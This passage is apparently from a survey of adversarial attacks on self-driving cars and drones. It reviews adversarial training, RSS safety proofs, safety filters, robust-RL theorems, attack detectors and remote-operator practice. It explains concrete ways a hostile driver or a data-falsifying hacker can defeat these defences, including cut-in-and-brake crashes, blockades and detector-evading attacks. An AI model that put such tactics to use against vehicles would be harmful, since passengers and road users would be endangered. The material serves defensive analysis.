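| Retrained against VCAT | TD3 | 3.0% | 10.8% | 6.3% |

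Training against random cars gave almost no protection against deliberate attacks, which suggests that ordinary variety in traffic doesn't prepare a car for them. The VCAT-trained car and the original car had similarly low crash rates against random cars, so those rates are little evidence that VCAT training helped.

The TD3 results are more informative because the victim had not practised against that attacker. Cai and colleagues report that TD3 did slightly better than their own attacker in the right-turn attacks, so it probably caused crashes in at least 24% of those runs before retraining. After retraining, the rate fell to 10.8%.

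But the comparison with other training methods is unfair. The cars trained against random or DDPG attackers faced the VCAT attacker, while the car trained against VCAT faced only other attackers. The table also has no result for the VCAT-trained car against a new attacker trained the same way as the VCAT attacker.

### Training a car against false readings

Two more recent studies by overlapping teams train cars against an attacker that falsifies their sensor data. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) both use the traffic simulator SUMO. The car under attack has to turn left across oncoming traffic and controls only its acceleration. It observes its own speed and heading and the positions and movements of the six nearest vehicles.

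The attacker picks an acceleration, and a program calculates small changes to the readings that will make the victim choose it. The attacker needs access to the victim's neural network and data, so it is a hacker rather than a hostile road user.

Both studies treat the encounter as a general-sum game, in which the two sides' rewards don't have to cancel out. The driver is rewarded for speed and penalised for collisions, while the attacker is rewarded only for collisions. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the driver's, the attacker might focus on slowing the car.

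The method of Fan and colleagues, called IGCARL, restricts what the driver may learn. With correct readings, it has to avoid actions that the attacker's own network rates as likely to cause a crash. It also has to respond in nearly the same way to true and falsified readings:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \pi(o) - \pi(o') \rVert^2\right] \le \epsilon_2$$

Here $o$ is the true observation, $o'$ is the falsified one and $\epsilon_2$ is a small tolerance. Training increases the penalty for breaking either restriction until the driver complies.

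In the CARRL method of Wei and colleagues, the attacker can interfere in at most 5 of 30 time steps, so it has to learn when interference does the most harm. Because attacks are rare, the driver stores attacked and normal experiences separately and draws half of each training batch from the attacked ones. It also uses a version of the consistency rule that applies only during attacks.

The success rate below is the share of runs in which the car completed its turn. DARRL is an earlier robust-training method, SAC_Lag is a safety-focused method that doesn't train against attacks, and PPO is ordinary reinforcement learning. The column headings give the largest change the attacker could make to any reading.

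| Study | Driver | No attack | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | IGCARL | 100% | 96.0% | 74.5% | 87.2% | – |
| | DARRL | 98.5% | 97.4% | 57.3% | 68.2% | – |
| | PPO | 100% | 41.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% | – |
| Wei and colleagues | CARRL | 100% | – | 96.3% | 95.6% | 61.3% |
| | SAC_Lag | 96.3% | – | 68.0% | 48.2% | 38.7% |
| | DARRL | 81.7% | – | 48.2% | 42.2% | 34.8% |
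| | PPO | 100% | – | 17.8% | 12.7% | 10.0% |

Both methods clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning under attack. Fan and colleagues report a gain of at least 27.9% over the best earlier method. This is a relative increase, from 68.2% to 87.2%, or 19 percentage points. Against the smallest changes, their driver did slightly worse than DARRL.

IGCARL also succeeded more often when the attacker could make larger changes, with 87.2% success at a limit of 0.05 and 74.5% at 0.03. The larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does, so an ideal attacker would do at least as much harm to the same driver. Either the attacker missed its best options at 0.05 or the drivers in the two tests were trained differently. If the attacker missed its best options, 87.2% overstates how robust the driver is.

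CARRL held up well until the limit reached 0.07, when it crashed in 38.7% of runs. Without any attack, it also drove 15% slower than PPO, averaging 10.98 metres per second compared with 12.97. Some of its advantage may come from driving slowly, but the study doesn't test an ordinary driver slowed by the same amount.

The baseline results vary a lot between the two studies. With no attack, DARRL crashed in 1.5% of runs in the first study and 18.3% in the second, although both used the same kind of turn in the same simulator. Small differences in training evidently affect the results, so the size of each method's lead is uncertain.

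These defences might not help against a hostile driver, and the consistency rule could even do harm if it made a car less responsive in general. A car should carry on as before when a hacker falsifies the distance to the car in front, but it has to respond when a hostile driver brakes and the distance really shrinks. Neither study tested its driving system against a car that used its own movements to attack.

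### Did anyone train a fresh attacker?

None of the three driving studies describes training a new attacker from scratch against the trained car. Cai and colleagues leave attackers that adapt to the defence for future work. In the two SUMO studies, the false readings are calculated from each driver's own network, so the attack adapts to some extent. But the attacker learned when to interfere and what acceleration to aim for, and a new attacker might learn a better strategy.

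Fan and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the readings and shifting them in the direction that most changes the driver's chosen acceleration. IGCARL's choices hardly changed. But these tests measure how steady the driver is from one moment to the next, not how often it crashes. A driver trained with TD3 looked steadier than the other baselines when the readings were shifted, yet it had crashed in 76.5% of runs under the main attack at the 0.05 limit.

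Wei and colleagues removed the limit on how often their attacker could interfere and compared CARRL with a version of the same driver that had trained against constant interference. CARRL's collision rate was 26.8% lower, but its success rate was 6.5% lower. More of its runs must therefore have ended with the car neither crashing nor completing the turn, which is a success for an attacker who wants to block a junction.

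Training fresh attackers would probably have taken little compute. Gleave and colleagues trained each of theirs in about eight hours on four processor cores, and both SUMO teams ran all their experiments on a workstation with a single consumer graphics card.

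## Can safety be guaranteed whatever the other agent does?

No vehicle in traffic can avoid every possible collision, because somebody can always ram it. Researchers have proved weaker guarantees that depend on assumptions about what other road users will do, and a hostile driver is the person most likely to break those assumptions. Most of the guarantees also cover only collisions and don't require the vehicle to make any progress on its trip.

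### A following distance with a proof

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three researchers worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage. They estimated that a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its cars cause no more than one death per billion hours, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

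RSS puts five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way when others fail to give it, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The first rule requires a following distance of at least

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

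or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula allows for the rear car accelerating at up to $a$ during that time. Afterwards the rear car brakes at $b_r$ or harder, while the front car brakes at $b_f$ at most. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

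Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and brakes at 4 m/s². The front car can brake at 8 m/s². Then

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 - 25 = 40.375 \text{ metres}$$

This distance is about two seconds of driving, the gap human drivers learn to leave. The cruise controllers that Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues attacked kept gaps of 3 to 15 metres. If the controllers had kept the RSS distance, the attacker at the head of the line could not have made the vehicles hit each other by braking within the assumed limit.

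The proof starts from the moment when the distance stops being safe. At that moment, the rear car still has just enough room to stop in the worst case the formula allows. RSS then requires it to brake until the distance is safe again or it has stopped, and not to set off while the distance is unsafe. Every dangerous episode therefore ends without the rear car hitting the front one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formally verified theorems for cars driving in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

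The result depends heavily on the numbers a designer puts in:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |

The proof fails if the front car's brakes are better than assumed, and the rear car can't determine how good they are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the assumed values, because a manufacturer that assumed the worst about every other car would build cars that block traffic. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) likewise treats the values as a balance between safety and usefulness that each society can set for itself.

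### A hostile driver in the gap

A 40-metre gap leaves plenty of room for another car to cut in. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) compares RSS with several other braking models and focuses on cut-ins because they carry the biggest risk of collision.

Suppose a hostile driver moves in 8 metres ahead of a robotaxi at the same 20 metres per second and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². If the taxi responds after half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the attacker's car 1.6 seconds after the attacker began braking, while travelling 8.5 metres per second (31 km/h) faster. Braking as hard as the attacker would reduce the speed difference to 4 metres per second, but the taxi would need a gap of 10 metres to avoid the collision, because it covers 10 metres before its brakes come on. Unless there is room to swerve, a human driver couldn't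 avoid the collision either, and would hit harder because of a slower reaction.

Under RSS, while another car moves across towards the taxi, the taxi's basic duty is only to avoid steering towards it, and the other driver has to stop moving across. If he carries on, the taxi must also brake or swerve, provided it can do so without breaking the basic rules towards anyone else. The taxi plans this manoeuvre by assuming that the other car will keep its present acceleration until it stops. A hostile driver can break that assumption by cutting in at a steady speed and braking a moment later, when the taxi has already begun the manoeuvre.

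The crash doesn't contradict the RSS proof, because the attacker broke the rule against reckless cut-ins. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, says that in such a case the controlled vehicle is "not held responsible". The proof requires all traffic participants to follow certain principles, as *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) makes explicit, but the designer controls only the protected car.

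Freedom from blame helps the taxi's owner, who can show that the other driver caused the crash, but it doesn't help a passenger with whiplash. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes a simulation in which a pedestrian collides with the front corner of a car, even though one party's behaviour counts as proper at every moment under the subset of RSS rules that the paper uses.

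RSS also requires very little of the car in front, although in most of the serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI examined, another vehicle ran into the taxi from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring the front car to speed up when another car approaches fast from behind, but decided against it because the front car might then have to accelerate for the driver behind and brake for the driver ahead at the same time. Without that duty, the taxi can calculate a separate limit on its acceleration for each nearby car and follow the strictest one.

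Cars approaching each other share the duty to brake. With the same numbers, two cars meeting head-on, each at 20 metres per second, need about 131 metres between them. If a hostile driver keeps coming, he will hit the taxi even if it stops within half that distance.

RSS might help most against attackers who want to stay within the law. Song and colleagues' attacker made Autoware drive into a parked police car by misleading its prediction of where the police car would go. RSS doesn't depend on such predictions, so in the example, a taxi travelling at 20 metres per second would have to start responding 65 metres before any stationary car. But the taxi has to detect the police car and measure its distance correctly, and many of the manoeuvres Song and colleagues found worked by blocking the victim's view. The planning proof doesn't cover perception errors, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set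 separate requirements for the car's sensors.

### Computing every way out

A computer can find safe states without anyone deriving a formula. Reachability analysis uses a mathematical model to compute which states a system could enter, and checks whether any of them is unsafe. If another agent is hostile, the designer needs to know in which states the vehicle can still escape, even if that agent always makes the worst possible move.

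The calculation starts with $S_0$, the set of all states in which nobody has collided. It then repeatedly removes states from which the vehicle can't be sure of staying in the set for one more step:

$$S_{k+1} = \{\,x \in S_k : \text{for some } u,\; f(x,u,w) \in S_k \text{ for every } w\,\}$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $u$ is the vehicle's action, $w$ is the other agent's action, and $f(x,u,w)$ is the next state. When a round removes no states, those that remain form the safe set.

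In a simple example, a taxi moves 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres per step and can change this by 1 each step. The car ahead may stop instantly at any moment. If the taxi is moving at 3 with only 1 metre of free road, it will crash on the next step even if it brakes, because it still moves 2 metres. The first round therefore removes that state. With 2 metres, the taxi can brake and survive the next step, but it is then moving at 2 with no room left and crashes on the step after, so the second round removes this state too. Further rounds remove nothing, so a taxi moving at 3 needs at least 3 metres of free road.

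RSS gives a similar kind of answer for two cars in a lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derived the boundary of the safe set by hand. They left extra room because their taxi may accelerate before it responds and may brake less hard than it can.

### Overriding a learned policy

Once a designer has the safe set, a safety filter can use it to check every action a learned policy proposes. If the action keeps the vehicle in the safe set whatever the other agent does, the filter allows it. Otherwise the filter substitutes one that meets this condition. In the toy example, suppose the taxi is moving at 3 with 5 metres free and its policy proposes staying at 3. That would leave only 2 metres, so the filter slows the taxi to 2, which leaves 3 metres, enough to stop safely.

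A gentler version begins to intervene before the vehicle reaches the edge of the safe set. It uses a function $h(x)$, called a control barrier function, which is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. At each moment, the filter chooses the action closest to the policy's proposal $\pi(x)$ that doesn't let $h$ fall too quickly:

$$\min_u \lVert u - \pi(x)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_w \dot h(x,u,w) \ge -\kappa\, h(x)$$

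$\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\kappa$ sets how abruptly the vehicle may approach the edge. As $h$ approaches zero, the maximum rate at which it may fall also approaches zero.

Filters are attractive because the designer doesn't have to understand the policy inside. If a strange movement by another car makes a neural network accelerate towards that car, the filter blocks the acceleration even if nobody knows why the network produced it. Adversarial training, by contrast, has to find each weakness before it can fix it. But someone must still construct the filter's safe set or the function $h$, and Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues note that proofs based on control barrier functions usually take extensive human effort.

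Errors in the filter's model can also cause errors in its decisions. Suppose a filter responds in 0.1 seconds and its model sets the taxi's maximum braking at 8 m/s², the same as the car ahead. With both vehicles travelling at 20 m/s, the filter would permit a gap of 2 metres. If the road under the taxi is wet and the taxi can brake at only 6 m/s², it needs a gap of more than 10 metres.

### Everybody on the pavement

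A filter that really allowed for every possible action would hardly let a taxi drive down a street. Suppose a person stands beside the road and can step out at 2 metres per second. The taxi is 5 metres long, responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s². As it approaches at speed $v$, it reaches a point where it can no longer stop in time. From there it has to travel its stopping distance plus its own length to get clear, which takes

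$$0.5 + \frac{v}{8} + \frac{5}{v} \text{ seconds}$$

A slow taxi takes a long time to pass, and a fast one needs a long distance to stop. Even at the best steady speed, about 6.3 metres per second (23 km/h), passing takes 2.1 seconds, long enough for the person to cover 4.2 metres. A taxi guaranteed to avoid this collision therefore could not drive at a steady speed past anyone standing within 4.2 metres of its path, so an attacker could stop it by standing on the pavement.

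A car that had to be safe whatever other drivers did could not use a motorway. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others, which no action of its own can make absolutely safe. They point out that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot.

Designers therefore leave some actions out of $w$. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes how Althoff and others calculate which areas other road users could reach, excluding behaviour for which those road users alone would be to blame in an accident. According to the paper, this approach, like RSS, can guarantee that a car won't cause a collision in the next second or two. This seems a sensible way to drive among ordinary people, but an attacker is most likely to choose the excluded actions.

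### More road users, far more states

Even with a restricted $w$, the calculation becomes enormous with several vehicles. Describing two cars on an open surface takes at least five numbers: the other car's position (two numbers), heading and speed, and the taxi's own speed. With 50 possible values for each, there are 312.5 million states, which a computer can handle. A third car adds four more numbers and raises the total to about 2 quadrillion. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues cite this poor scaling as a reason to search for individual failures instead of trying to prove that there are none.

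A method that needs less computation considers each of the other vehicles separately and keeps the taxi in a state that is safe from each one. This can fail when two attackers cooperate. On a narrow street, a taxi could escape a car approaching from the front by reversing, and a car approaching from behind by driving forward. If both approach at once, neither escape works, even though the taxi counts as safe in each separate calculation.

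RSS avoids such conflicts on a road where all the lanes run side by side, because the duties it imposes there never contradict each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that contradictions can arise where routes of different shapes cross, so they added definitions for junctions and merges. A drawback of this simplicity is that the taxi has no duty to escape from the car behind it.

### What researchers have proved about learned policies

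Another approach tries to train a policy whose worst result is provably as good as possible. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticised nearly all defences for being designed to resist one known attack, which left the attacker free to design another. Two other works from 2023 prove results that cover every attacker, but only in restricted games.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, consider zero-sum games in which two players move at the same time. Gleave and colleagues had warned that self-play may settle into an equilibrium that holds only against small changes in policy. PATROL instead looks for one that holds against every change. It trains several policies for each side, pairs each policy with the strongest opponent found so far, and improves it against that opponent. The theorem says that the resulting policies $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$ satisfy

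$$V(\pi_1,\pi_2^*) - \varepsilon \;\le\; V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*) \;\le\; V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2) + \varepsilon$$

for all policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, where $V$ is the first player's expected return. If the first player is the victim, the right-hand half means that no attacker can push its return more than $\varepsilon$ below what it gets at the equilibrium. More training reduces $\varepsilon$, but the bound in the proof requires four times as many episodes to halve it.

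The victim can still lose under this guarantee. In You Shall Not Pass, the game with the runner and the blocker, one of PATROL's two players won only 24% of games against its own training partner. If those policies were exactly at the equilibrium, the theorem would guarantee that player a win rate of only about 24%.

The theorem also requires $V$ to change smoothly as the policies change. This may not hold in driving, where a tiny difference in steering can separate a near miss from a crash. Guo and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't hold for turn-based games such as Go, and that they haven't yet extended the method to games with more than two players. Peng and colleagues similarly object that a defence built for two opponents in a zero-sum game isn't suited to attacks by apparent bystanders. The proof also relies on a large enough neural network being able to represent $V$ accurately,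 but training may not find such a network.

The method did well in practice when Guo and colleagues trained fresh attackers against the finished policies in six complex games, including simulated robot contests and StarCraft II. On average, these attackers won less often than the victim's own training partner. Ordinary play also improved, whereas the hardened Go program lost ordinary strength. In You Shall Not Pass, an existing opponent won 13% of games against one of the PATROL players, compared with 28% against its counterpart trained by self-play. But the attackers in the robot contests trained for about 30 million steps, and a longer or better search might still succeed.

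In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) consider a situation closer to traffic. The two agents may originally have been cooperating, and the attacker may have only partial control of one of them, as a hijacker might. At each step, that agent follows the attacker's policy with probability $\beta$, which they call the attack budget, and otherwise behaves normally.

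Their training method lets the attacker learn much faster than the victim, so the victim always practises against something close to the worst attack on its current policy. They define the victim's exploitability as the negative of its return under the worst attack, and prove that its average during training comes within any chosen margin $\delta$ of the lowest possible value. The required number of rounds grows polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and other quantities. In the version meant for practical use, the victim's learning rate shrinks with $\delta^8$ and the attacker's with $\delta^4$, so halving the margin makes the victim's steps 256 times smaller.

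The proof covers policies stored as a table, with a separate probability for every action in every state, but not neural networks. For two cars with 312.5 million states, such a table would be huge, and an amount of training polynomial in that number could easily be impractical. The proof also assumes that training can reach the relevant states often enough from the starting ones.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Kuhn poker, a tiny card game, and on RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling contest too complex for the proof to cover. In both, its victims were less exploitable than those trained at the same speed as their attackers. In RoboSumo, new attackers also did worse against its victims than against those trained by self-play. The researchers left the case of several independent attackers to future work.

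They also prove a limit on the damage a partial attack can do. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the victim can't lose more than

$$\frac{2\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $20{,}000\beta$. But the victim's whole return can't exceed 100, so the limit is informative only when $\beta$ is below 0.005, meaning the attacker controls fewer than one step in 200. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may be loose. A hostile driver in his own car controls every step, so the limit is uninformative in that case.

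### Arriving as well as not crashing

A passenger wants two things, which the notation from the cruise-control attack can express as

$$G\,(\text{no collision}) \;\land\; F\,(\text{arrival})$$

RSS and safety filters address only the first half. They can make the second half less likely, because an attacker who knows that a car will always restore its safe distance can use this to slow it down. If he cuts in 20 metres ahead of the taxi at 20 metres per second and keeps a steady speed, the taxi has to slow by about 3.5 metres per second before the distance is safe again. He can then slow down too, and repeat this until both cars have stopped, even though RSS is working exactly as designed.

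A computer can also calculate the states from which the vehicle is sure to arrive. It starts with a set containing only the destination and works backwards, adding every state from which some action leads safely into the set whatever the other agent does. At the crossing where a hostile pedestrian steps forward every second, the calculation ends without adding any states, because even with one move left, the car can advance safely only if he stays back. No driving policy that rules out hitting him can therefore guarantee arrival.

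The provable defences have the same limit, because a policy that waits forever may have the best worst case and so satisfy the theorem.

Guaranteeing progress therefore requires an assumption about the attacker. With an attack budget, the person at the crossing would step forward only a fraction $\beta$ of the time, and the three moves would take

$$\frac{3}{1-\beta}$$

seconds on average. At $\beta = 0.8$ this is 15 seconds, and at $\beta = 1$ the car never passes. The assumption is reasonable for someone who gets bored or has to dodge other traffic. It fails for a man who parks his car across the lane.

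Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow a careful driver to affect others, because a car that waited for a gap large enough to change lanes without slowing anybody would hold up traffic. Under their rules, a car without priority may enter a junction if the traffic with priority has room to stop. This helps the taxi make progress among drivers who prefer to avoid a crash, but it doesn't guarantee that the taxi gets through, because a hostile driver can refuse to slow down.

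An operator could instead avoid dead-end streets and choose routes that leave more than one way out. Suppose a taxi is halfway along a 200-metre street when someone on foot blocks one end. At 10 metres per second, the taxi reaches the other end in 10 seconds, while a person running at 5 metres per second covers only 50 metres. Here the backwards calculation would find a guaranteed escape, provided that the taxi can turn round or reverse and the attacker has no accomplice.

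A drone can flee in more directions than a road vehicle, but a hostile drone may be faster. If the attacker flies at 150 km/h and the delivery drone at 100 km/h, a lead of 500 metres lasts 36 seconds, in which the delivery drone covers one kilometre. An operator that always kept the drone within that distance of a secure landing site, with allowance for the descent, could guarantee that it would land with its parcel before the attacker caught it from behind, although the delivery would be delayed.

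## Can an attack be noticed and answered while it happens?

A vehicle that could recognise a hostile road user would not have to treat everyone as a possible enemy. It could drive normally most of the time and save its most cautious or unusual manoeuvres for attacks. But recognising an attack only helps if the vehicle has a response available that doesn't suit the attacker.

A detector can do little about a driver who cuts in and brakes, because the crash may come in under two seconds. Detectors are more useful against attacks that last for minutes, such as a blockade or a diversion, and against someone who tries the same attack on many vehicles.

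### Unusual activity inside the network

Some detectors read the activations inside a policy's network. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) describes one for robots whose policies turn images and instructions into movements. It scores how far a run differs from successful ones, and the alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold:

$$T_\delta = \inf\{t : s(\tau_t) > \delta\}$$

Here $\tau_t$ is everything the robot has observed and done up to time $t$, $s$ is the score, $\delta$ is the threshold and $T_\delta$ is the time of the first alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs with at least one alarm.

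Measuring false alarms per trip is stricter than measuring them per check. Suppose a self-driving taxi checks for attacks ten times a second, or 12,000 times on a 20-minute trip. If each check has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, about 70% of trips will have at least one.

Designers can set the alarm threshold from recordings of normal operation, as *DeepFense* (2017) does for image classifiers. For a 1% false alarm rate, they choose the score that 99% of the normal recordings stay below. The rate holds only for conditions like those in the recordings, so a taxi moved to a new city may raise far more alarms.

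The robot probes predict failure from any cause, and nobody was attacking the robots. Unusual activations don't identify an attacker either, because some ordinary opponents in humanoid sumo also produced them.

*BehaviorGuard* (2026) describes a detector that monitors the actions a policy chooses in two-player contests, such as You Shall Not Pass, for signs of backdoors planted during training. Changes in one agent's behaviour were a poor signal by themselves, because agents also adapt to ordinary opponents. Adding a measure of how quickly the pattern of behaviour changes gave the most reliable detection. The tests used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked games for each contest, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%.

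### Unusual neighbours and unusual routes

A detector can monitor other road users. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) combines three detectors for video from a car. One looks for strange scenes, one for strange relative motion between two road users, and one for individuals who don't move as predicted. The second seems the most useful here because hard braking may be normal, but not when it happens every time a robotaxi approaches.

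Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to infer what a driver wants. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward that would explain a driver's behaviour. In principle this suits the problem well, since an adversarial agent differs from other drivers in its aim. But an attacker who drives normally until the last two seconds gives the detector almost no evidence. The method also looks for unusual behaviour in general, which includes bad driving.

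An attacked vehicle's movements can also show that something is wrong. *Cybersecurity-Focused Anomaly Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a car that registered the gap ahead as ten times its real size, and the car kept speeding up and slowing down. A detector could learn this pattern, although stop-and-go traffic produces a similar one.

Detecting a blockade requires a different check, because a stationary car doesn't behave erratically. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that has a separate part for each kind of failure. One part measures how consistent the robot's planned actions are from moment to moment. The other uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to judge whether the robot is making progress.

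Tracking a vehicle's progress toward its destination is also the way to detect a diversion. A delivery drone could record which aircraft caused each avoidance turn and how far those turns have taken it from its destination. A car could record whether the same vehicle was in front each time it missed a turn. Such a detector measures the harm itself, so an attacker can't evade it just by moving more naturally. He would have to divert the victim less or use several vehicles to do it.

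### Why almost every alarm would be false

Suppose that one encounter in 100,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of other encounters. In 10 million encounters there are 100 attacks, of which it catches 99. It also raises 99,999 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.99999} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}011}$$

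Catching more attacks would hardly change this, because even a detector that caught every one would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real alarm. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. Showing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 ordinary encounters with no false alarms, far more than a test with 1,000 clean games provides. A large robotaxi fleet could collect 300,000 encounters in days.

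Waymo's fleet drives over 4 million miles a week and has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, according to the company's *Advice not control* (2026). At one encounter per mile, the detector in the example would send them about 40,000 alarms a week, or between three and four an hour for each assistant. An assistant could keep up with that, but would see a real attack only about once in 300 hours. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can teach operators to ignore alerts, which seems likely here.

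Such an alarm can still justify a response that does little harm. If only one alarm in about 1,000 is real, responding is worthwhile when the harm it prevents in a real attack is more than about 1,000 times the harm a needless response causes. Leaving a slightly longer gap to the vehicle ahead might meet that threshold, but pulling over with a passenger on board probably wouldn't.

### An attacker who knows about the detector

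An attacker can train against the detector as well as the victim, by adding a penalty for being caught to its reward. *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (2025) analyses this trade-off for an attacker who controls a system's actuators, the parts that carry out its commands. The probability of missing the attack after $n$ observations falls roughly as

$$\beta_n \approx e^{-nD}$$

where $D$ measures how much the attacker's behaviour differs from normal. If the detector makes one observation a second and $D$ is 0.1, it needs about 46 seconds to reduce the chance of a miss to 1%. An attacker who halves $D$ doubles this time, and one who behaves exactly normally is never caught.

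An attacker who stays close to normal behaviour to avoid detection usually does less damage, so a detector can help even if it never raises an alarm. But some attacks do just as much damage while looking normal. Pedestrians often stand in front of a car for a few seconds, and Song and colleagues found crashes that a law-abiding driver could cause.

Attackers who falsify data have even more freedom. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) describes attacks on an agent's observations that are undetectable in theory, and *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* reports an attack that evaded two detectors in Atari games. A hostile driver could hide less than these attackers because he can't rewrite what the victim observes.

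The defender can also train against attackers that adapt. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026), an attacker falsifies travel times to send cars along slow routes, while a detector learns to spot the false reports. The training uses PSRO, a population method. The detector is penalized for each false alarm, because otherwise it could do well by raising the alarm constantly.

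*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an attacker who intercepts a system's data and learns how the system behaves. The paper's detection method must learn in proportion to how much the attacker learns, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If something similar holds on the road, a company that stops collecting data after release will fall behind an attacker who keeps learning.

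### What the vehicle can do by itself

Slowing down makes most crashes less severe, but stopping helps attackers who are trying to block a vehicle in. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) says that a car brakes to a full stop after a collision and notifies the company's staff. That is the correct response to an accident, but a human driver who suspected a staged crash might first drive to a busier street.

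Rerouting works better before the vehicle is trapped. TechSpot reports that Waymo passengers can use the app to change their destination or ask the car to pull over. Newser's *It's a Risk of Driverless Taxis That May Come as a Surprise* describes a woman whose robotaxi was followed by a car full of men. She didn't know how to change the route, and the emergency operator said police couldn't respond to a moving vehicle. The men gave up just before she reached home. A car that reroutes automatically would help such a passenger, but an attacker could also use that response to push the car towards a street he has chosen.

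Edging forward may persuade someone who is bluffing to step aside. At 2 miles per hour a car takes almost six seconds to move its own length, which gives people time to react, but it can still knock somebody down or run over a foot. SFist raises the question of whether a robotaxi should try to escape an attacker if it might hit him or a bystander. The case for escaping is much weaker if the alarm is false, because the supposed attacker is then innocent.

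A drone under attack can climb, turn back or land. Landing prevents a mid-air collision, but it may let a thief take the parcel or endanger people on the ground, so the drone needs a secure site within reach. Panda and Guo simulated a response that keeps the drone flying. Their drone carries several policies, each trained to withstand a different amount of disturbance, and keeps an estimate of how well each suits the current attack. It draws a random number from each estimate, uses the policy with the highest draw, and gives old evidence less weight so that it can switch when the attack changes.

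The adaptive method produced shorter flights and fewer conflicts than methods that didn't adapt. However, the attacks falsified the drone's sensor data, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would cope with a real hostile aircraft.

### What a remote operator can do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote staff help self-driving vehicles. None would disclose how often staff give this help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Their answers show that they handle stuck vehicles differently.

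Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, lets its staff only give advice. If staff don't respond to a request, the truck is supposed to make itself safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Zoox's letter describes a similar arrangement for its robotaxis.

Tesla allows its staff to do more. According to its letter, they can nudge a car forwards or backwards a short distance and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. They must start from a standstill, and the car's software must grant them control. Tesla says this lets it move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive.

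Waymo's letter says that its staff never drive the cars. A car requests advice when its software identifies a situation as ambiguous, receives an answer within seconds, and can reject it. Waymo also has a tool that prompts a stopped car to move at 2 miles per hour, only to get it out of a lane on a fast road. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

These arrangements don't suit an attack that takes two seconds, and Waymo says that remote assistance isn't meant for avoiding collisions. Waymo's assistants also don't watch the cars continuously. There are about 70 of them for 3,000 vehicles, so each would have to watch more than 40 cars. An attack that the car's software doesn't flag as ambiguous may therefore go unnoticed until the car has stood still for a while.

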